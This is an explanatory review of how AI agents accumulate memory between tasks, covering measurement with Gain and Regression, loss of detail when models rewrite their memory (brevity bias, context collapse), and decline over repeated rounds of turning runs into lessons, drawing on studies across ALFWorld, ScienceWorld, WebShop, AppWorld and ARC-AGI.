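# Self-reinforcing errors and entrenched habits in the accumulated memory of AI agents

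## How agents keep memory between tasks and how harm from it is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step. The model issues an action, such as a command or a click, reads the result, and picks the next action until the task is over. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they do not change while the agent works. Without added memory, the agent starts every task with no record of earlier ones and can keep repeating the same mistake.

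Many agents therefore keep a memory store, which is text outside the weights that the agent writes during one task and reads in later ones. The simplest thing to store is the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions in one run and what it observed after each. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), places two other kinds of content above trajectories: critiques of a single run, and general rules compressed from many similar runs. Both are lessons. A lesson is any rule, strategy, workflow or summary that a model infers from trajectories and stores. Consolidation is the step that turns trajectories and older lessons into new or revised lessons.

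Memory can let an agent improve with practice without anyone retraining the model. This is cheap, it works with commercial models whose weights are closed, and people can read what the agent has learned. But the memory also stores the agent's errors and accidental habits, and the agent then acts on them. The agent can even perform worse than it would with no memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that got worse on the same problems its memory came from.

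### One household task through the loop

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. The agent types commands such as "go to countertop 1" and reads a sentence or two in reply. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives a constructed example in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table.

The agent first searches its store for similar tasks and finds five, three of which failed. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it was not holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it, and in the third, it used up its steps searching cabinets for a microwave that the opening description had already listed. The other two runs, with an apple and a loaf of bread, succeeded. The model uses the three failures and the apple run to write three rules: hold the object before heating it, heat it before placing it, and go straight to the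 microwave. The agent then takes the egg, heats it and sets it on the table in six actions, and the simulator reports success. The run goes into the store with its outcome.

The designer decides whether the agent keeps the three rules after the task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou built a system that discards them, but the better-known systems keep what they infer, so we assume this agent does too. The cycle then has four steps, described here in a slightly simplified version of Wang et al.'s notation. Task number k is τₖ, its trajectory is eₖ, and the outcome yₖ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Mₖ is the store of trajectories and Sₖ is the store of lessons when the task begins.

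| Step | In symbols | In the egg task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Cₖ = R(τₖ, Mₖ ∪ Sₖ) | The search returns five earlier runs, plus any stored rules that fit |
| Act | eₖ ~ π(τₖ, Cₖ; θ) | The model, with weights θ, produces the six actions |
| Record | Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ {(τₖ, eₖ, yₖ)} | The run joins the store, marked as a success |
| Revise lessons | Sₖ₊₁ = U(Sₖ, Aₖ; Mₖ₊₁) | The new rules Aₖ join the old ones, or replace or amend them |

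R is the retrieval rule, which selects part of the memory because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The sign ~ means that the trajectory is a random draw, so the same model can act differently on the same input. U is whatever the system does to its lessons after a task, from appending new ones to rewriting them all. In a raw-episode memory, S stays empty and the agent works from past trajectories alone.

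The weights θ carry no index k because they never change. The agent's behaviour still changes, because it depends on both θ and the retrieved text Cₖ. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, as its memory paired with a choice of model, so changing the memory changes the policy.

This is a feedback loop because the agent produces the evidence it later learns from. A lesson in the store shapes the next trajectory, that trajectory enters M, and the model draws further lessons from it. If a false rule keeps the agent away from the fridge, no later run will record what was in the fridge, and nothing in the store will contradict the rule. Good lessons compound in the same way. In Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), *Agent Workflow Memory*, an agent working with online maps first learned a routine for finding a place by name, then used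 it to build a longer routine for finding the place's zip code.

The outcome y is a weak point because many settings have no direct way to check it. ALFWorld's simulator can check whether the egg is on the table, but in those settings a language model has to judge from the trajectory whether the run succeeded. The same model may act, grade its own work, write the lesson and later follow it.

### What the systems store

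Six systems recur in the experiments. Reflexion is the oldest and most limited. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it on its next attempt at the same task. The store usually holds only the last one to three reflections.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons across tasks. Its agent keeps a list of insights that the model changes by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting entries. A new insight starts with a score of two and is removed when its score reaches zero. At test time the agent sees the whole list, along with its past successes on the most similar tasks.

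Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores workflows, which are step-by-step routines with specific details replaced by slots. For example, "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. When no worked examples are available, AWM draws workflows only from runs that a model has judged successful. ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategy notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body. It draws these notes from both successful and failed runs, also as judged by a model, and simply adds each new note to the existing ones.

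*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps one running text of strategies and code snippets, which the model revises as it goes without ever seeing the correct answers. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), responded to the risks of such rewriting. Its memory is a playbook of separate items, each with counters for how often it helped or misled. The model proposes small additions and edits, and ordinary code merges them in.

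The names can mislead, because researchers often have to alter the systems they compare. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let every system read each training run only once. Their version of ExpeL therefore had no failed and successful attempts at the same task to compare, which is half of what the original learns from. They also left out its retrieved examples, so a poor ExpeL score in their tables applies to a reduced version of the system.

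### Where researchers test them

Besides ALFWorld, four test environments matter most. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary science experiments, such as melting a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday errands by writing code that uses the interfaces of apps such as email. ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden transformation from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. All five are much tidier than an office or a real home, and their results are checked automatically, so researchers can run the same tasks hundreds of times with and without memory.

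### What to compare with what

The basic comparison is with a no-memory baseline, the same agent doing the same tasks with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Memory systems usually add new instructions as well as a new store, and the instructions may help on their own. To separate the two effects, Suzgun and colleagues also ran their system with the memory always empty. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 from four given numbers, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% with a plain prompt, 19% with the full instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with the memory working. Comparing only with the plain prompt would have attributed to memory the nine-point gain that came from the instructions.

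Held-out tasks are ones that played no part in building the memory, so success on them means that what the agent stored carries over to something new. These tasks vary in how much they differ from the training tasks. Lee and colleagues tested ALFWorld both in rooms that the training tasks had covered and in rooms the agent had never visited, and half of their AppWorld test required apps absent from training. Testing on the tasks that built the memory is less demanding, so failure there is stronger evidence that the memory is harmful. An agent that does badly on new tasks may have learned nothing useful for them, but if it gets worse at the tasks it trained on, the stored text has harmed it.

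Researchers plot a learning curve, which shows success against the number of memory updates, because a single test at the end cannot show whether the memory was better halfway through. Whether the curve can show a decline depends on how success is calculated. Shinn and colleagues plotted the share of ALFWorld tasks solved so far over repeated attempts, reaching 130 out of 134. This curve cannot fall, because a task still counts as solved even if the agent would later fail it. *Agent Workflow Memory* reports the average success over all tasks to date, which can fall, but slowly. If an agent solves 60 of its first 100 tasks and then 8 of the next 20, its success rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, but the running average is still 57%.

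Wang, Panaganti and Zhou used a design that would catch this. They gave each agent ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, they froze the memory and ran the agent on the complete held-out set (134 tasks for ALFWorld), without adding anything from those test runs to the memory. Each point on the curve is therefore a new measurement of the memory at that stage, on the same tasks.

### Gain and Regression

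Even a clean success rate leaves something out. Suppose an agent without memory solves 60 of 100 tasks. With memory it again solves 60. It looks as if the memory did nothing, but the tasks it solves need not be the same ones:

| | Solved with memory | Failed with memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without memory | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Failed without memory | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

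Memory has fixed ten tasks and broken ten others, so the average success rate is unchanged, but anyone who relied on the agent for one of the broken tasks is worse off.

Lee and colleagues separate the two effects. Let Bᵢ be 1 if the agent without memory solves task i and 0 if it fails, going by the majority of three runs. Let Wᵢₜ be the result on the same task with memory in trial t. Then

Gain = Pr(Wᵢₜ = 1 | Bᵢ = 0)

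Regression = Pr(Wᵢₜ = 0 | Bᵢ = 1)

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves once it has the memory. Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. In the example, Gain is 10/40, or 25%, and Regression is 10/60, or about 17%. The percentages differ, even though both count 10 tasks, because the agent had previously failed 40 tasks and solved 60.

Gain is measured on the tasks an agent fails without memory and Regression on the tasks it solves, so Regression has more effect on the overall success rate as agents get stronger. If a is the share of tasks that the agent solves without memory, memory changes the success rate by (1 − a) × Gain − a × Regression. When a is 95%, a Regression of only 2% cancels a Gain of 38%. Stronger agents also leave fewer failed tasks on which to measure Gain. In Lee and colleagues' ALFWorld test, the agent without memory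 failed only 10 of 235 tasks, so a different result on one of them changes Gain by ten percentage points. Regression is measured on the other 225, where one task changes it by less than half a point.

### Why the agent without memory has to run again

Some tasks that an agent solves without memory but fails with it would have failed anyway, because a language model's output varies from run to run, as do some environments, such as those with a simulated customer. For example, an agent without memory might solve each task in a set four times out of five. If a task counts as solved when most of three runs succeed, about 90% of the tasks will count as solved, and the agent will fail a fifth of those on a fresh attempt. This gives a Regression of 20% with no memory involved.

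The remedy is to run the agent without memory again and score the new runs as though they came from a memory system. Lee and colleagues ran three more such trials, compared them with the same reference results Bᵢ, and got a Regression of 9.7% from chance alone. Only Regression above this level counts as harm added by a memory system. Suppose that in the 100-task example, a rerun without memory fails six tasks that the first run solved and solves six that it failed. Memory then accounts for about four of the ten breakages and four of the ten repairs. Gain needs the same correction because a second try also solves some tasks that the first one missed by bad luck.

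A Regression at or below the floor does not prove that memory did no damage, because memory can also make an agent more reliable. If memory raises success from 80% to 95% on the tasks the agent solves four times out of five, Regression on those tasks falls from 20% to 5%, and that improvement can hide failures that memory causes on other tasks. Finding those failures requires examining individual runs. Lee and colleagues took the tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but then failed with it, and had a second model compare the failed run with a successful one. In 171 of 355 cases, the second model found no link between the failure and anything in memory. The count is rough because a run does not always show what caused an action, but it suggests that about half of the apparent harm may be noise, even on tasks the agent had seemed to solve reliably.

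Lee and colleagues built each memory once and froze it, so their Gain and Regression measures describe the memory at one moment, without the loop running. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran the loop for ten rounds but reported only overall success rates, so a fall in one of their curves could mean that the agent was breaking more tasks, fixing fewer, or both.

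## Loss of detail when a model rewrites its whole memory

An agent's memory can get worse even when nothing false is added, because each time a model rewrites stored text it leaves something out, and the agent may never see that part again. Zhang and colleagues, who built ACE, named two forms of this loss. Brevity bias is the tendency of prompts or memories to become short and generic as they are repeatedly optimized. Context collapse is a sudden loss of accumulated content when a model rewrites its whole memory at once.

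### Brevity bias

The evidence for brevity bias comes from a related field, automatic prompt optimization. In *The Prompt Alchemist*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a prompt that would make a language model write good tests for Java code. They tried several tools, including OPRO, which starts from a few prompts, scores each by how much of the code the resulting tests exercise, keeps the best ones, and asks a model for a new prompt that differs from them and scores higher. OPRO ended up producing repeated sentences that began "Create unit tests to" and asked, in slightly different words, for a check that the code behaves as expected.

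The search narrows because the model writes each new prompt by looking at the prompts that survived the last round, so the candidates stay similar. The scoring probably narrows it further. Gao and colleagues scored prompts on a sample of only ten bugs. Advice that helps with one unusual kind of code barely raises an average score, while a bland instruction does no harm on any kind of code.

The optimized prompts also kept the faults of the originals. In one example, the code under test copies part of a time series and raises an error if the end of the requested range comes before the start. The model wrote a test for this code under each prompt. Both tests used an empty series, so the range ran from 0 to −1, and neither handled the resulting error.

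Gao and colleagues observed prompts becoming similar, not shorter. Their own method condenses each lesson into a single sentence because they worried that long prompts would hurt performance. But their results do show that specifics matter. With ChatGPT, the best starting prompt led to tests that covered 45.6% of the code's lines, and existing optimizers reached between 44.6% and 46.6%. Gao and colleagues' method reached 53.8%, but only 44.2% when they removed its details about the surrounding code. Those details were facts about the program under test rather than lessons from experience, so the extension to agent memory is Zhang and colleagues' own inference.

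*Agentic Context Engineering* predicts that loss of detail will do harm in tasks that depend on many particulars, such as operating several apps or labelling financial filings with 139 categories. A puzzle like the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule. The paper's comparison of its method, ACE, with GEPA, an optimizer that favours short instructions, only partly supports this prediction. On medical diagnosis, GEPA raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 75.2% to 76.4%, while ACE's long playbook raised it to 90.2%. On turning questions into database queries, the two scored almost the same (52.2% and 52.9%), and GEPA did better on the harder questions.

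### The collapse on AppWorld

For context collapse, Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld in the mode that regenerates the entire cheatsheet at every step. The model receives the old text and the latest run, and has to write out the complete new text. Anything it does not repeat disappears. After 60 steps the memory was long and mildly useful. One step later it was almost empty:

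| | Memory size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

The new text was about 1/150 of the length of the old one, and the agent went from 3 points above the unadapted agent to 6.6 points below it. This drop is surprisingly large, because an agent with almost no memory should score roughly the same as the unadapted agent, 63.7%. The surviving 122 tokens may have been misleading, or Dynamic Cheatsheet's instructions, which tell the agent to search the cheatsheet for strategies before it acts, may do harm when there is nothing to find.

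This single case study doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Even if only one rewrite in a hundred caused a collapse, an agent that rewrote its memory 60 times would have a 45% chance of at least one. But full rewriting can remain useful through many updates. In Zhang and colleagues' main AppWorld test, Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9% across four scores, compared with 42.4% for the unadapted agent. It also beat the unadapted agent with GPT-5.1, but did slightly worse with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B.

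### Smaller losses, and a memory that held up

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows rewriting lose detail on a smaller scale. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a rule for grid puzzles in which a large frame encloses other objects, with a formula for cases where those objects also had to be mirrored. A later rewrite replaced the formula with a step for recolouring the objects, and by the last version a step for shifting them had replaced the recolouring step. The core of the rule, to find the frame and delete it along with everything outside it, barely changed.

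One of that paper's prompts shows how easily a rewrite can delete things. The model returns a full replacement list of strategies and can keep an old entry by citing its number, but any entry it fails to cite vanishes. In one call, the memory held a rule for joining two grids side by side, and the new tasks were both about objects inside a frame. The model returned two rules about frames, and the joining rule was gone. Nothing in the output distinguishes this from sensible tidying. (Wording can also wear away slowly over many updates, as when "max size" became an unnamed numeric attribute after 50 rewrites.)

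The best contrary evidence comes from Zou (2026), *Can an LLM dream?*, which gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model updated its memory under a size limit that rose from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens. After the tenth night it answered 76% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 14% when the memory held only as much of the most recent conversation as fitted. Older facts were no harder to recall than newer ones. All 30 runs in the study ended with a memory within 1,200 tokens of the limit, so none finished in a collapsed state.

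This result does not show that full rewriting preserves detail, because Zou's memory was a list of items, and the model returned edits to it instead of a new text. Opus 5.5 is also much newer than DeepSeek-V3.1. Either difference could explain the result, and the study has no condition in which Opus 5.5 rewrites the whole memory. The study's 14% baseline is also easy to beat, since after the tenth night it holds most of that day's conversation and nothing from the previous nine days.

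### Why one bad rewrite is hard to undo

When a model rewrites its whole memory, it takes earlier lessons only from the old version, which it then overwrites. At step 62 on AppWorld, the model would have had a 122-token memory to work from, whatever the memory had contained at step 60. If the system also discards its trajectories, the agent can relearn the lost lessons only from new tasks, which may not raise the same problems.

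Restoring a saved copy of the step-60 text would have reversed the damage, if someone had noticed the drop. A system can also keep its raw records and regenerate the lessons from them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory that rebuilds nearly all of its derived content from work records whenever the format changes. Its author acknowledges having no evidence that this performs better than incremental rewriting.

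*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that make many attempts to beat their own best solution, provides some indirect evidence. One version of the agent replaced each past attempt with a short digest and could look up the full record when needed. Another compressed its history without this arrangement. The two found improvements equally often over the first tenth of the attempts, but after that the agent with digests found them 24% more often. It also beat an agent that kept only its last six or so attempts, in full, by 18%. The digests covered 42 attempts on average and took up less space, so the advantage may come from seeing more history rather than from being able to recover the originals.

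Sometimes an agent accidentally keeps the old version when it rewrites its memory. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the memory was a folder of scripts and notes for each game. When the agent rewrote a script, the new version dropped between 38% and 74% of the old one's functions, depending on the run. Some of those functions were presumably obsolete. In the three runs with Claude Opus 5, the old functions were still on disk because the agent saved each new version as a separate file.

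### How ACE avoids full rewrites

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE so that the model never has to reproduce its old memory. Suppose an AppWorld agent has to add up a month's payments, but reads only the first page of results and gets the wrong total. The Generator does the task and marks which playbook items helped or misled it. The Reflector then reads the run and works out what went wrong, refining its critique up to five times. The Curator turns the critique into one or more short items, such as a rule to keep requesting pages until none are left. The same language model plays all three roles.

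Ordinary code then appends the new item under its own identifier, or updates an existing item and its counters. To remove duplicates, it converts items into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and merges items whose embeddings are very close. It can do this after every addition, or only when the playbook gets too long.

The playbook is protected against collapse because the Curator adds to it instead of rewriting it all. If the Curator writes ten vague words, the playbook gains those words and keeps everything else.

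With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the AppWorld average from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had correct answers during training and to 57.2% when it did not. GEPA reached 46.4%. When the agent learned during the test, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%. On two financial tasks, ACE trained with correct answers raised the average from 69.1% to 81.9%. On AppWorld, agents with a playbook read more than twice as many tokens as agents without one, although providers charge less for text they have already processed.

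These gains could come from better lessons as well as from avoiding rewrites. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without incremental updates on AppWorld's standard test set. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes every task in it.

| | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE with full rewrites | 67.3% | 46.4% |
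| ACE with incremental updates | 76.2% | 64.3% |

Incremental updates account for 8.9 of the 12.5 points ACE gained on tasks, which is the paper's strongest evidence that full rewriting hurts performance. The comparison covers one model and one test set, and it includes only final scores, so it cannot show whether the rewritten playbook collapsed at some point or never became detailed. The other parts of ACE contributed less. Training on each task only once lowered the average over all four AppWorld scores from 59.4% to 56.8%, and removing the Reflector as well lowered it to 55.1%.

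Another of their tests does not fit well with their argument that models do best with long, detailed memories. On the task of labelling financial filings, the model scored 78.6% with the playbook capped at 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a cap of 100,000. For this task at least, a short playbook worked just as well, provided the model did not have to rewrite it.

Itemized memory also doesn't prevent an agent from learning bad lessons. When the agent learned during the test without access to correct answers, ACE lowered its accuracy on the same labelling task from 70.7% to 67.3%. The group that named context collapse also built ACE, so tests by other groups are stronger evidence. In one such test, *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), long ACE playbooks helped on WebShop and ALFWorld but cut the success rate on AppWorld from 78.4% to 46.6% in one setting.

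A long-lived memory needs some removal or selection, because a store that only grows will eventually exceed what the model can read. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) includes a stream of 5,000 crafting tasks in which the agent put its entire store into every prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate was only between 4% and 8% for the first 2,000 tasks. The store then outgrew the model's limit of 272,000 input tokens, so the model rejected every later request and the success rate stayed at zero. The store still held every detail, but the agent could no longer read any of it.

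### What one compression discards

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tried to measure how much a single summary loses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug measurements, each a short sentence with a compound, a target and a number. The model summarized the list's 111,000 characters in about 3,000, a 36.7-fold compression. They then asked it about 20 randomly chosen facts using only the summary. It answered 8 correctly, said it did not have the information for the other 12, and never gave a wrong number. When given the full list, the same model answered nearly everything correctly.

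The 60% loss is uncertain because it comes from twenty questions in one run, which are compatible with anything from about 22% to 61% of the facts surviving. Even the low end looks too high. If 40% of the facts had survived, the summary would have held 800 of them in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters each, which is hardly enough for the number alone. A second experiment in the same paper found much greater loss. Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold compression. Claude Opus did best of the four models tested, but still dropped to 15% at tenfold compression. The two results cannot both come from the same process, and the second is more plausible.

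Either way, this is close to a worst case. The facts were independent of one another, so there was no shared pattern to summarize, whereas lessons from similar tasks overlap a great deal. Zahn and Chana also propose a replacement, a database that stores each fact separately, and they compare it with an extreme form of the approach it would replace.

In their other test, which is closer to an agent's work, they scattered 20 unusual project decisions through a long conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 where the usual default is 3. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the decisions survived, then 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. Compression also increased with each round, from 9 to 17 to 31 times, so repetition may have little to do with the decline. The model did not flag the missing decisions. A direct question about a missing fact can lead the model to report the gap, but when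 an unusual retry limit is lost, nobody asks about it and the model uses the default.

### When a partial memory is worse than none

A summary often keeps the conclusion and drops the steps that led to it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when that conclusion is wrong. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at 4 dollars each and 9 pens at 2 dollars each, for a total of 46 dollars. Kwon inserts a false subtotal of 27 dollars for the pens, which leads the model to a total of 55 dollars. A second session begins with only a short note from the first, and the user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong without giving the right one.

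When the note kept the prices and quantities, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total 99% of the time and Grok 4.3 did so every time. Neither model ever recovered it from a note that kept only the wrong total, even when the note was padded with extra text. Kwon acknowledges that this failure follows from arithmetic, since nobody can recompute a total without the prices.

Given an empty note, Llama and Grok declined to answer in all 96 trials. Given the note with the wrong total, Llama answered wrongly in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Kwon's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", is too broad, because only four of the eight models tested did worse with the faulty note. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either note.

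Their caution depended on being able to decline. Software that calls a model often requires it to return a number. When Kwon imposed this requirement on six of the models, they repeated the wrong total planted in the inherited note between 49% and 100% of the time. When the note was empty, any number they gave was a guess, and none matched the planted total.

Whether this makes a faulty memory worse than an empty one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compared distorted and missing memories on questions that required the memory, and counted any failure to answer correctly. In three models, distorting the memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5. By that measure, an empty memory is slightly worse. Kwon's result matters when a confident error does more harm than no answer, as it does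 when an agent acts on the answer.

Most of Kwon's notes came from templates, so the experimenter decided what they left out. In a smaller test, a model wrote the summaries. As the space for them shrank, recovery after a correction fell from 46% to zero, and the reader repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials. A more serious limitation is that Kwon planted the errors. When Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes, it did not repeat them in any of the ten cases. Ten cases is very few, but the mistakes in an agent's memory are mostly its own, so tests with planted errors may overstate the danger.

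Kwon also ran the test as a loop, with a new purchase at each step and each summary feeding the next. One error planted at the start made about seven of eight running totals wrong, while none were wrong without it. Keeping the prices worked until the list no longer fit in the note, and after eight purchases it didn't help at all.

In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.8, the note had room for only part of the list, and in all 96 trials the model added up the surviving items and presented the sum as the full total. Kwon then added one line stating how many of the original items the note contained. With that line, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 6.

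## Decline over many rounds of turning experience into lessons

A model that has to work out what its runs have in common can write wrong rules as well as lose detail, and its next update starts from those rules. Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built ACE) follow this process over hundreds of updates in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In their main tests, they gave the model successful runs or correct solutions to learn from, so that bad experience could not explain a bad memory. The memory usually helped at first and then got worse.

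### Rise and fall on the agent benchmarks

On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini revised its lessons after every four runs. The agent's score peaked at around step 20 and fell until step 100, whatever the size limit on the memory, and sometimes ended below the no-memory baseline. In a longer test, the model went through the same 485 runs twenty times. The average score on 44 test cases was 7.45 after the first pass, −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth. The test cases included tasks on powering a motor and on identifying the life stages of animals. The memory had entries on both after the first pass, but on neither by the tenth.

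On WebShop, Dylan Zhang and colleagues used AWM to turn past purchases into workflows. The success rate fell from 0.64 with workflows from 8 runs to 0.20 with workflows from 128, which was also the rate with no memory. An agent that read logs of the runs instead showed no such decline. Repetition seems to be a bigger problem for AWM's memory than loss. In one test, the model went through 128 perfect demonstrations three times, and the number of workflows grew from eight to sixteen. Six of the original eight were unchanged. The new ones repeated the same routine of searching and choosing options, each for a different type of product, such as shoes or electronics.

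Starting with a good memory did little to prevent decline. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful runs into ten pieces of advice in a single call. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated this memory 200 times, and three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 attempted 48 test tasks with the original and updated versions. The largest solved 41 tasks with the original advice and 22 after 200 updates, compared with 19 without memory. The two smaller models improved to 35 tasks each over the first 20 updates and then fell to 15 and 16, when each had solved 15 without memory.

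By the end, 21 of the memory's 38 entries were instructions to light the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. The useful advice that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside had disappeared. In a similar run, a single update merged 50 entries into one (context collapse), and the largest Qwen model solved 24 tasks, down from 37. These runs show that a weak model can ruin a good memory, but not that GPT-5.4 would have ruined its own.

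*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes from this research that the harm depends on how much the model has written rather than on any single bad update. The merger of 50 entries into one is a counterexample. The survey also cites a benchmark on which agents that simply read their recent history outperformed several purpose-built memory systems.

Results also depend on how the runs are grouped. On ALFWorld, a memory written from all the runs at once scored 17 to 38 points higher than one built from the same runs in small batches. Writing lessons separately for each type of task worked better than pooling the types, and batches that mixed types did more damage than batches of one type.

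### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

To see where the lessons go wrong, Dylan Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, which generates grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects with one of seven changes to them. For example, the model may have to recolour the largest object, or mirror every object inside a frame. Each selection rule defines a family of puzzles, so the researchers can check whether a lesson mixes up different families. The model answers by writing a short program that transforms the grid.

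In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles it had solved without memory, updated its lessons after each one, and repeated the whole sequence ten times. It had the correct solutions at every update, but afterwards it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved at least 18. The body of the paper reports the 52.6% as 54%, and the abstract wrongly gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed.

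Ten repetitions of the experiment gave a less dramatic result. The model averaged 55.8% with the memory it had updated puzzle by puzzle and 70.0% with the memory it had written in one go. The 14-point difference is about four times its standard error, so updating puzzle by puzzle really was worse. But the model no longer stayed near 100% with the memory written in one go, so it may not have been able to solve these puzzles reliably in the first place.

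A second test suggests that it could not. The researchers widened the set to 33 puzzles, taking every one that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

An average of 58.5% on 33 puzzles means the model solved about 19.3 per run. If the 33 include the original 19, the other 14 contributed at least 7 of the 19.3, because the model solved each of them at least half the time. That leaves at most 12.3 for the original 19, or 65%. So the 100% starting point was probably luck, which is why measuring Regression requires a no-memory rerun. Against a true baseline of 65% or less, the one-pass memory did not lower accuracy, and updating puzzle by puzzle lowered it by at most about 9 points instead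 of 44.

The results for the 33 puzzles are better evidence of harm. The way the researchers chose the puzzles guaranteed the "33 of 33" in the first row, but it cannot explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come from the same memory at different stages. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for the 13 puzzles that the model failed in all ten runs. If it had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it would fail ten times in a row less than once in a thousand.

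The two columns also show that after one pass, the model could no longer solve a third of the puzzles at all, even though its average accuracy had barely changed. So it must have become more reliable on the other 22, which it now solved about 83% of the time. Over the next nine passes, only two more puzzles became unsolvable for the model, but its success rate on those it could still solve dropped to about 64%. The first round of lessons helped the model with some puzzles and kept it from solving others, and the later rounds mostly reversed the improvement.

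The decline was milder on 50 puzzles that were not used to build the memory. GPT-5.4's average score over ten runs was 51.8% after 100 updates, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400. It scored 38.6% without memory, so even the degraded memory was probably not harmful on balance. With 32 puzzles per update, the scores did not decline steadily, going from 56.2% to 50.4% and then to 59.0%.

### How good runs become bad lessons

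Dylan Zhang and colleagues identify three faults. In the first, the model groups runs that have little in common. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, the memory held only one strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle in which it only had to erase every object of one colour. With the memory, GPT-5.4 mistook that colour for the frame's and returned an empty grid, failing all ten test grids. Without the memory, it passed all ten with a program of a few lines.

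Sometimes a lesson combines pieces of several puzzle families into a procedure that no puzzle uses. One entry about frames added a step to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape, and another to mark the centre of the matching object inside. GPT-5.4 could tell the families apart, but when it was free to choose what to keep, it took 568 puzzles to collect clean examples of all six. A model that has to write lessons from every eight new puzzles must start long before then.

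The second fault is that the model drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. One ScienceWorld entry recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance. That advice works for boiling water but not for freezing it. Similarly, in ALFWorld, the more often the model drew lessons from tasks that involved putting an object somewhere, the worse the agent did when it had to clean the object first.

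ExpeL has the model vote on its own insights, but the resulting scores did not reveal this. Its highest-ranked ALFWorld insight began as specific advice about examining one object with another, with a score of 28. After 200 updates the score was 99, but the insight had become advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal, which the agent would do anyway. Each edit had raised the score, even when it replaced the idea. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (2026) describes a deployed system that instead counts how many times the model has independently derived a lesson. This count measures support better, but it carries over when lessons merge, so a merged lesson could still get credit for content it no longer has.

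A test on ScienceWorld measured how such entries build up. The agent moved through 15 kinds of task, either starting a new memory for each kind or adding everything to one store. Its final score was 203 points lower with the single store. By a language model's judgment of the entries, the single store collected overgeneralized lessons at about five times the rate of the separate memories, and useless ones at about twenty times the rate.

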